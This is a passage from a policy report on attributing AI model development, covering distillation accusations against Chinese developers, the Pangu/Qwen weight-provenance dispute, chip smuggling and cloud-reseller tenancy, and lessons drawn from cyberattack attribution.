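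Release dates allow a partial check of the agencies' claims about DeepSeek. The agencies said its campaign had helped to train V3 and R1, and listed Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. But DeepSeek released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January 2025, before any of those three models was available, so the three could have contributed only to later versions. Older GPT-4 models were available early enough to contribute to the first versions. The timing matters because the agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading for leaving out the cost of distilled data, and that figure was for the first version of V3.

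### From accounts to a company, and from a company to a model

Developers who cannot buy access directly can buy it from a reseller. Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. The September advisory also describes intermediaries that automatically hide details about the user. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that companies spread their requests over several providers "to avoid single-point detection". Each provider then sees only part of a campaign.

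Suppose five developers use the same reseller. Internet addresses and payment details may identify the reseller, but they can't show which developer sent the requests, so investigators need other evidence, such as metadata left by one developer's staff. The content of the requests may not help much, because developers running campaigns at the same time often want the same skills, such as coding. Even if investigators name the right company, they might overstate the number of its requests by including those of the reseller's other customers.

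Even perfect account records show only who collected the answers. Showing that a particular model was trained on them takes more evidence, such as training records or a witness. Comparing weights does not help with distillation. Similar answers are weak evidence because models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, according to research cited in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025).

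### Pangu and Qwen

An earlier dispute concerned Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei released it on 30 June 2025, and anyone could examine its weights. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had enlarged Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and trained it further. The paper lists six names, but zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the author was unnamed and claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

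Each layer of a model has four matrices that control how it relates the words in a text to one another. Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the numbers in each matrix were spread, which gave four curves per model, running from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean exactly the same shape. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. The curves also stayed similar in another Qwen model, which Alibaba was known to have made by enlarging a smaller one.

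Huawei's code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei replied on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global reported that Huawei also said it had used other developers' open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the notice, since a developer can reuse published code and still train its own weights.

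The correlation is harder to explain away, but it is a coarse measure, reducing millions of numbers to one per matrix. Twelve models form only 66 pairs, too few to show how often unrelated models would score above 0.9. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that newspapers in several countries covered the claim while there was "no neutral party able to rerun the numbers". HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy.

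More sensitive tests now exist, including Zhang and Goldstein's, which compares the individual numbers that two models use to represent the same words. In one experiment, it detected a link between two models that split text into tokens differently, as Pangu and Qwen do. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new set of tokens and retrained it. The test found no significant match with the original after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but an overwhelming match after 3.3 billion. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among "models of unclear origin" and say they did not design their method to make direct accusations.

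A test like this could settle whether Pangu and Qwen descend from the same weights, but not who at Huawei knew or whether anyone had done wrong. Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under a licence that lets others modify it and use it commercially, so the main charge against Huawei was that it had lied about training Pangu from scratch. Huawei could have answered much of that charge by letting a neutral examiner inspect copies of Pangu saved early in training.

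A single unusual clue can be more convincing than a high correlation. In 2024 the developers of the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 suspected that a project called Llama3-V had copied it. Zhang and Goldstein describe a test of whether a model could give the modern equivalents of rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones. An independently trained model would be unlikely to know them. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as a case in which investigators showed substantial copying.

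### The accusers' interests

Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It also supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argued in its February statement that distillation strengthens the case for them. The US government wants to preserve America's lead in AI. American developers have reason to be careful about accusing others of copying, because authors, artists and media organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as a new round of technology controls. The accused companies and Beijing have an equally strong interest in denying the accusations.

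These interests affect how much weight an accusation deserves by itself. If Anthropic would have accused MiniMax whether or not MiniMax was guilty, the accusation is no evidence of guilt. But if Anthropic's metadata does lead to MiniMax, it is as strong as the same metadata would be from a disinterested party. An auditor trusted by both sides could inspect the records without making them public.

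### What followed

The accusations led to threats of sanctions, but by mid-October the US had apparently imposed none for distillation. In April a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to create a public list of the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, an obstacle that better attribution would not have removed. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for companies that conducted covert distillation on an industrial scale.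 Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

Being named does not seem to have stopped the companies, if the accusers are right. Five months after Anthropic named Moonshot, Kratsios accused the company of distilling a more recent Claude model. Anthropic reported further industrial-scale attempts in October, according to Zhou.

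Technical defences may have had more effect. In October Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI had missed its planned release date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. If true, this also supports the accusation against Z.AI, since such safeguards would be unlikely to delay a company that wasn't relying on distillation. But this is one person's account, and a company that is running late has reason to blame outside obstacles.

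The September advisory also recommends secretly giving worse answers to accounts suspected of distillation. A provider can do this without knowing which company is behind an account, but the practice may penalise innocent customers, who would have no way to find out or appeal. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires even less attribution, because it restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres whether or not they have distilled anything. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

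## Front companies, cloud resellers and hidden tenants

Data-centre operators can obey the US rule of November 2026 only if they know who their customers are. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers direct and indirect access by Chinese companies, so an operator whose customer is a reseller has to ask about the reseller's customers too.

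### What each party can see

The table lists the parties that may stand between a chip factory and whoever wants a model trained. A tenant is a customer that uses rented chips. A beneficial owner is the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls a company, even if its papers name someone else.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Orders from distributors and server makers | Where chips go after resale, and who uses them |
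| Chip owner | Purchase papers, serial numbers, rent received | What its customers' customers do |
| Data-centre operator | Who leases the space, power use, volume of network traffic | Names of cloud customers, what the machines compute |
| Cloud provider | Accounts, payments, which machines each account used, how busy they were | Who is behind a customer that resells, what a model is for |
| Reseller | Its own customers' accounts and payments | Who secretly owns or funds a customer |
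| Tenant | Code, training data and the finished model | Sometimes even which building the chips are in |
| Beneficial owner | Who ordered the work and why | Often the technical details |

A large cloud company often owns its chips, runs the data center and deals directly with tenants, so it can answer most of an investigator's questions without help from other companies.

A cloud provider can often recognise AI training without reading a customer's data, because training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and the chips exchange data at regular intervals. But training a chatbot for a bank could produce much the same pattern as training a model to attack electricity grids.

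Chip makers have a limited view of where their chips end up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, and individual chips become much harder to trace once they are installed in servers. Company names can also mislead. Haslam (2026), in *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*, reported that one of the two companies had changed its name after the US blacklisted its Chinese parent.

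### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. In 2023 it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Megaspeed quickly bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company under US sanctions for aiding China's military. By December 2025 Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

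US officials have investigated whether Megaspeed sent some of these chips on to China, which would be illegal without a licence. They have also examined whether it is really a Chinese company. Ownership matters because sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply such chips to a company headquartered in China or to its foreign subsidiaries, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains.

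The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was "not necessarily illegal". Thairath Online names Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main customers.

To learn this much, the reporters visited sites in four countries, interviewed more than 30 people, and studied shipment records, business registrations, videos and photographs. Business listings led them to a data centre in Malaysia, but also to a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur.

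Suspicions that Megaspeed diverted chips to China rest partly on a Bloomberg report, quoted in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*, that the company had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when checking its data centres. The chips Nvidia did not see might be in China, but they might also have been in storage, in transit or at sites it did not visit. Nvidia has said it found no evidence of diversion. Techzine's *Banned Nvidia chips shipped via Singapore to Chinese data center* (2026) later reported that banned chips had reached a data centre in China linked to Megaspeed and its former chief executive, Alice Huang.

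The investigation has been slow. It began in 2024, according to a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Later that month, Singapore's prime minister said his country had investigated Huang and released her because there was no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating the company.

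Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count could show where the chips are now, but not who used them last year.

On 23 November the US added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, and will presumably refuse licences to sell them American technology. The official reason was a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the government did not say any diversion had occurred.

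The listing resembles the milder sanctions Baliga and colleagues studied, because the government can impose it on evidence too weak for a conviction. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, so the listing may have added less to the company's losses than it seems.

### Charges, a guilty plea and press reports

US prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. These charges are allegations, but at least one case has led to guilty pleas. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had used false shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

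In a larger case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server maker, worked with a Southeast Asian company, which they call only "Company-1", and a "rotating cast" of brokers to divert servers to China. Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified the company as a Bangkok firm central to Thailand's national AI effort and said that Alibaba was one of several final customers. The public case against Alibaba therefore comes from these sources rather than from prosecutors. In July an Nvidia employee was also implicated, according to *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating Supermicro smuggling scandal* (Martindale, 2026).

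A Chinese national faces charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server held eight chips, a common number, they would have held about 7,300 chips in total.

Authorities can lose track of a shipment once it crosses its first border. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said his government did not know "for certain" whether they had stayed there, and that it had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

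Investigators in these cases traced chips to sellers, and sometimes to buyers. None of the cases appears to have publicly linked the chips to a particular AI model, a link a government would need to punish someone for training one.

### When renting was lawful

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer usually didn't need a front company to use restricted American chips, because it could rent them abroad under its own name. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

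The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in November 2025. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from Aivres, a server maker partly owned by Inspur. Indosat sold the servers' computing power to INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The chips had passed through several companies and ended up serving a Chinese developer, much as in the smuggling cases. But they stayed in Indonesia, Indosat knew who its customer was, and the arrangement was apparently lawful.

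The November rule requires a licence to supply chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 has a TPP of just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's chips would far exceed that. Data centres that work together as one system count together, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after receiving the chips.

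Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The government says some earlier rentals were already illegal, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls that contestable, so a company that rented out chips in 2025 may not know whether it broke the law.

The rule makes an exception for systems that recommend products or posts to online shoppers and social media users. A data centre that relies on this exception has to know who its tenants are and what they compute, and a contract or a power reading may not be enough to show that.

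The rule could also make tenants harder to identify. INF Tech had little reason to hide when renting was lawful, but a Chinese developer that cannot get a licence now has a reason to rent in someone else's name. Customer records may therefore become less reliable just as governments start to depend on them.

### One training run, three layers of tenancy

Suppose a developer called Orchid trains a model in Malaysia on 10,000 H100s from 1 March to 29 April. The chips are in a data centre owned by Harbour, which leases a hall to Northway, a cloud provider. Northway rents machines to Kite, a reseller, and Kite rents them to Lantern, a small company in Singapore. Orchid secretly owns Lantern.

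An investigator finds the building in satellite images and learns that one hall drew an extra 13 megawatts for 60 days, which suggests a large training run. To find out whose it was and which model it produced, the investigator needs five more kinds of records.

| Records | Who holds them | What they connect |
|---|---|---|
| Lease and power readings | Harbour | The hall to Northway |
| Machine assignments | Northway | The machines to Kite |
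| Customer assignments | Kite | Kite's machines to Lantern |
| Ownership and bank records | Company registry and banks | Lantern to Orchid |
| Training logs and saved copies of the model | Orchid | The run to a model |

The dates have to match as well as the names. A list of Northway's current customers would be useless if someone else rented those machines in March. The records may be in several countries, and a government can't simply order a foreign reseller to hand them over.

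Suppose Kite deletes its customer assignments after 30 days, and the investigator asks for them in July. Kite had five customers that spring, and any of them could have used the machines. Payment records may narrow the list. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the run cost about $29 million, and perhaps only two of the five paid that much. If no other evidence separates those two, the investigator can be only 50% sure that Lantern used the machines.

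If Lantern's ownership records are missing instead, the investigator knows who rented the chips but can't punish Orchid. Lantern may have one director, no staff and no money. A fine would bankrupt Lantern, and Orchid would keep the model.

If each of the five kinds of records has an independent 90% chance of being available, the investigator has a 59% chance of obtaining all five. Adding another reseller would lower this to 53%. An informant can make up for missing records. For example, an engineer at Orchid could connect the company to the model without help from Kite.

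### Checking customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies supplying large amounts of computing power do the same. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run similar checks.

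In the invented case, this would have helped only if Northway were American. Kite would then have had to ask who owned Lantern, although Lantern could have lied. The department does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December 2026.

In June 2026, two members of Congress proposed a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). One sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said it would stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy". But Northway might see nothing suspicious about Kite, and Kite could lose a $29 million customer by reporting Lantern.

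Some checks are already compulsory. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip sales to China if the buyer uses "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The rule relies on the buyer to investigate its own paying customers.

The November rule goes further by requiring data centres and chip exporters to check for any direct or indirect ownership by people or companies in China and the other listed countries. It also applies to foreign companies that use American chips, so it would cover Harbour and Northway even if neither were American. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients. That risk gives each company a reason to question the next one in the chain.

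These checks can still fail. The licence requirement depends on what a company knows, and Harbour could ask sensible questions and still receive false papers. The rule also depends on a company's nationality rather than on how dangerous its project is. If Orchid were a French company, the rule would give nobody in the chain a reason to find out what it was training.

The US now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. This requirement depends less on knowing the final user. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the rule, also says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion. That threat might persuade Malaysia to demand Kite's records. Baliga and colleagues object to blaming a government for every attack from its territory, but this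 threat is narrower because it concerns governments that allow evasion to continue.

### Reports, warning signs and location checks

Requiring companies to report large training runs could preserve evidence that they would otherwise delete. If Kite had to report Lantern's run when it started, the report would still exist after Kite deleted its own records a month later. The 2024 proposal included this requirement for cloud providers whose foreign customers trained large models.

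A separate US requirement, from an executive order of October 2023, applied to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Orchid's run would have been too small to qualify, because 10,000 H100s running for 60 days at typical efficiency do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The EU's AI Act requires notification at a lower threshold of 10²⁵, but it also relies on the developer to come forward, and a developer that rents through a front company is unlikely to do so.

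In May 2025 the Commerce Department published a list of warning signs for companies that sell chips or computing power. The list advised them to check whether a data centre could run the chips it was ordering. This is a good way to catch a buyer that orders more chips than its data centres can run, as officials suspect Megaspeed of doing. It would not expose Orchid, because Harbour has the chips, power and cooling that it claims.

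Location checks have the same limitation. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Repeated checks could reveal that chips had moved after an inspection. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. But Orchid's chips never leave Malaysia, and a location check can't show who is using them.

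Congress has considered strengthening both kinds of control. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote use of chips as well as their export. Neither appears to have become law by early December. The department wrote its November rule under its existing powers, by attaching conditions to the supply of chips. A new law could protect such rules against legal challenges, but investigators would still need Kite's records and need to know who owned Lantern.

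### Is frontier training too large to hide?

These problems matter even for the most dangerous models. Training them takes so many chips that governments can probably find most of the sites, as Koopmanschap and Barten's satellite experiment suggests, but finding a site does not reveal whose training run it hosts. A satellite image of a building with 50 tenants would look the same whichever of them was training a dangerous model. Nvidia and US officials had both inspected Megaspeed, and reporters had visited several of its addresses, yet there are still disputes about its owners, its customers and chips that nobody has publicly accounted for.

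A government that knows only which data center hosted a dangerous project could hold the compute provider liable or sabotage the building, but either response might harm innocent tenants.

The objection is partly right, because fewer customers could have paid for a larger run. At the same assumed price, 60 days on 100,000 H100s would cost about $290 million. Few companies can spend that much, and a provider would normally negotiate such a contract with people it had met. A front company would also have trouble explaining where the money came from.

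Smaller runs are harder to attribute. If better algorithms let Orchid train an equally dangerous model on 1,000 chips, the run would draw about 1.3 megawatts and cost $2.9 million. It would still exceed the threshold in the November rule, but the satellite method would miss a data centre built only for that run, and many more customers could have afforded it.

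## What tracing cyberattacks has taught

Investigators of cyberattacks have dealt with rented machines, front companies and false names since the 1990s. They have a much longer record than anyone tracing AI models, and it includes some serious mistakes.

### How investigators trace an intrusion

Rid and Buchanan interviewed analysts in companies and governments about how they work. Technical specialists study how the intruders got in and what they did. Other analysts combine these findings with political and intelligence information to develop competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. If the stakes are high enough, they may ask a separate team to repeat the whole investigation. The order varies. For example, the specialists may start with a spy's tip about where to look.

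The technical work often starts with a trace that matches an earlier attack, such as an internet address or a malicious file. The table lists some common clues, with examples from Rid and Buchanan.

| Clue | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | US prosecutors cited the domain-name servers that five Chinese army officers used | Intruders can hijack a computer without its owner noticing |
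| Code | The spy program Duqu shared rare modules with Stuxnet | Many hackers use the same common tools |
| Working hours | The officers' malware asked for instructions only during Shanghai office hours, with a break for lunch | Easy to fake |
| Language | The authors of the Careto malware used Spanish slang and Spanish computer settings | Easy to fake |
| Targets | One program searched for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue" | Several governments may want the same files |
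| Mistakes | The hacker Hector Monsegur once forgot to turn on his anonymity software | Careful intruders make fewer |

Several weak clues can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Suppose there are 12 equally likely suspects and three clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply to 125, and investigators can be 92% sure of the culprit. But an intruder who fakes working hours will probably fake the language settings too. If the three clues together are worth no more than one, investigators can be only 31% sure.

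Investigators can rule out suspects who lacked the capability for an attack before looking for a signature. Whoever built Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the Iranian plant, as well as centrifuges of the same type to test the worm on. Rid and Buchanan conclude that probably no group outside government, and few governments, could have tested the worm, let alone built it.

Investigators may have to find a person before they can connect a machine to an organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was studying an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration records led him to a man called Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats and buildings, and Hartley matched the pictures to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but some other security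 companies are more sceptical about research into online identities.

Analysts also have to say how sure they are. Rid and Buchanan recommend using words of probability, as intelligence agencies do, and admitting what isn't known. They warn that prejudice can fill gaps in the evidence. In their hypothetical example, Saudi investigators trace an attack to Saudi Shia activists and assume that Iran ordered it, although the evidence doesn't show that.

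### Two investigations from 1998

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, someone broke into American military networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. The Department of Defense mistakenly attributed the intrusion to Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before the investigation, called Solar Sunrise, found that three teenagers were responsible.

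The evidence against Iraq was weak. Intruders from almost anywhere could have gone through a computer in Abu Dhabi, and the timing looked suspicious mainly because officials already expected trouble with Iraq. A list of hostile governments would also have left out the real culprits.

Another series of intrusions, Moonlight Maze, came to light the same year. Spies had taken helmet designs, atmospheric data and other material from US agencies, military contractors and universities. The FBI struggled at first. In early 1999 the Department of Defense joined the investigation, adding intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead pictures of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. Investigators eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

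Rid and Buchanan use Moonlight Maze to argue that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. They also warn that a political crisis can develop faster than an investigation, as nearly happened in Solar Sunrise.

### From "no return address" to public accusations

In 2010 the US deputy defense secretary, William Lynn, said that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Two years later Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned potential attackers that the United States could locate them. In the same speech he described an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's activities in cyberspace. Journalists took this as an accusation, but Panetta offered no evidence and never explicitly linked Iran to the attack.

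Public accusations soon became more specific. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a detailed report on a group it called APT1 and linked to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. By then companies were publishing more useful evidence than governments, and Rid and Buchanan found fewer forensic details in the indictment than in Mandiant's report. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to the usual view, investigators have attributed much of the significant activity.

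The Sony case shows why an accusation may fail to persuade people. In late 2014 hackers damaged computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal files. The FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware and overlapping internet addresses. Many security experts were unconvinced, and some suspected a former employee. Schneier (2015) explains in *Attack Attribution and Cyber Conflict* that the FBI could not show why it was so sure, because much of its evidence was classified and probably came from the NSA. For example, the NSA might have had recordings of phone calls about the attack, but publishing them would have revealed how it obtained them.

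In 2018, almost four years after the attack, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over it and published much more of the evidence. If the United States had asked an ally to join in sanctions in 2014, the ally would have had to decide largely on trust.

Schneier's *Attributing the Sony Attack* argues that as technology gives more people the means to attack, it becomes harder to tell random hackers from major governments.

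### QTFY, 2026

American agencies now publish far more technical evidence. On 26 August 2026 the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force issued a 36-page advisory about a hacking group that called itself QTFY. The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) attributes the group to the company Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. More than half of the advisory is a list of internet addresses, files and other traces that organisations can look for in their own networks.

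The list helps readers check whether QTFY's tools were in their networks, but it does not show who was behind the tools. The agencies say the company has business relationships with units of China's Ministry of State Security and that the group includes former soldiers. The background section does not explain how the agencies know this or how they linked the group to the company. The timeline of attacks does not show who ordered each one.

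That may be hard to establish even with good intelligence. QTFY's members bought and sold access to victims' networks, so the people who broke into a network may not be the ones who later used it. The group also ran QTRouter, which hides the origin of internet traffic by sending it through commercial proxies, cloud servers and hijacked household devices. According to the FBI and its partners, both QTFY's staff and Chinese government staff in several places used QTRouter. As with the reseller Kite, tracing an attack to the service would not identify the user.

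The timeline begins in May 2018 with a failed attempt to enter the US Department of Energy's network and ends in June 2026 with a failed attempt on an election system. In between, QTFY took data from more than 300 organisations in a single campaign. The agencies published this advisory more than eight years after the first attack on their list, though they may have identified the company much earlier.

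### Do higher stakes make attribution easier?

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in 2015 that the many unpunished cyberattacks are weak evidence of how well governments could deter serious ones. Most attacks do limited damage, so victims put little effort into finding the culprit. After a serious attack, a government will assign more investigators, use its intelligence agencies and perhaps be willing to reveal some secrets. An ambitious attack also takes more preparation, which gives the attackers more chances to make a mistake.

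In the earlier formula, this extra effort would raise the likelihood ratio, L. With 12 suspects, raising L from 20 to 100 would increase investigators' confidence from 65% to 90%. With 50 suspects, confidence would rise from 29% to only 67%, still too low for a government that wants to be 75% sure. Higher stakes can therefore make up for a longer list of suspects, but only up to a point.

The Moonlight Maze case supports Lindsay's argument, because investigators succeeded after the military added people and sources. Rid and Buchanan also find that the effort put into an investigation often depends on how much damage was done. A company may ignore an intrusion that did no obvious harm.

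Other cases fit Lindsay's argument less well. The high stakes in Solar Sunrise also made a hasty mistake more dangerous. Iran had strong reasons to investigate the failures that Stuxnet caused, but it did not recognise them as an attack. European researchers discovered the worm because it had spread to computers around the world. Greater effort helps only after somebody has noticed the attack, and the most capable attackers are usually the best at hiding. Known cases are also a biased test of the argument, because they leave out any serious attack that victims still mistake for an accident.

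### What naming an attacker achieves

The Dutch government has argued that a state facing public blame will make different calculations from an attacker that can stay anonymous. Rid and Buchanan collected some of the most direct evidence, which comes from security companies that watched how hackers reacted to reports about them.

| Operation | What happened after publication |
|---|---|
| APT1 | Activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until almost 160 days after the report |
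| Careto | The operators dismantled it within an hour |
| Miniduke and Icefog | Both disappeared, although the reports named no suspect or country |
| NetTraveler | The operators moved their control servers to Hong Kong and carried on |

These are before-and-after observations with no comparison group, and each company counted only the activity it could see. APT1's operators might have spent the 41 days setting up new servers or switched to victims that Mandiant did not monitor.

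Miniduke and Icefog are especially informative because nobody had publicly accused their operators. The operators may have feared being identified next, but a simpler explanation is that the reports helped defenders recognise and block the operations. On that explanation, the reports worked by denial rather than punishment. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* argues that attribution problems do not strongly hinder denial.

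The effect of indictments and sanctions is harder to isolate, because governments often combine them with diplomacy. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. Around that time the United States had charged the five army officers, threatened sanctions and reached an agreement with China on commercial hacking. China was also reorganising its armed forces. FireEye's count cannot show which of these contributed to the fall, and some groups may simply have become better at hiding.

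Naming Iran did not prevent further attacks. Iranian hackers attacked the American casino company Las Vegas Sands after US officials had linked Iran to attacks on American banks. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that cyber deterrence depends mainly on political resolve. Private companies can help identify attackers, but only governments can impose sanctions. Rid and Buchanan warn that if accusations have no consequences, attackers may stop worrying about getting caught.

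### Proposals for an independent attribution body

Since about 2017, researchers have proposed an international organisation to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its findings. In a version from the research organisation RAND, experts from companies and universities would do the work without government representatives. Such a body might be more credible than an accuser with a political interest in the result, and it could help countries that lack strong intelligence agencies.

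Governments have several reasons to resist an outside organisation that attributes cyberattacks. They would have to share secret evidence with it or accept a verdict reached without that evidence. In the Sony case, a panel without the NSA's material might have reached a weaker conclusion than the FBI, which would have helped North Korea. Governments also want to choose when to accuse another state, because a public finding can create pressure to respond. Those that carry out cyberattacks would also be helping to build an organisation that might expose them.

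*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes a legal standard under which a state that publicly accuses another must provide enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. This would not require a central body. Eichensehr notes that the United States, Britain and France have opposed such evidentiary standards. The QTFY advisory might meet the proposed standard for some of the intrusions, since outsiders can test the technical traces, but probably not for the company's relationship with the ministry.

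### What AI changes

AI weakens some of the clues investigators have relied on. An attacker can use a model to rewrite code, remove language mistakes or imitate another group's style. Skill also becomes a poorer guide to identity if a beginner with a good model can do what once took a trained team. It was already an imperfect guide, because criminal groups sometimes include state hackers working on the side (Lohn, 2025, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*).

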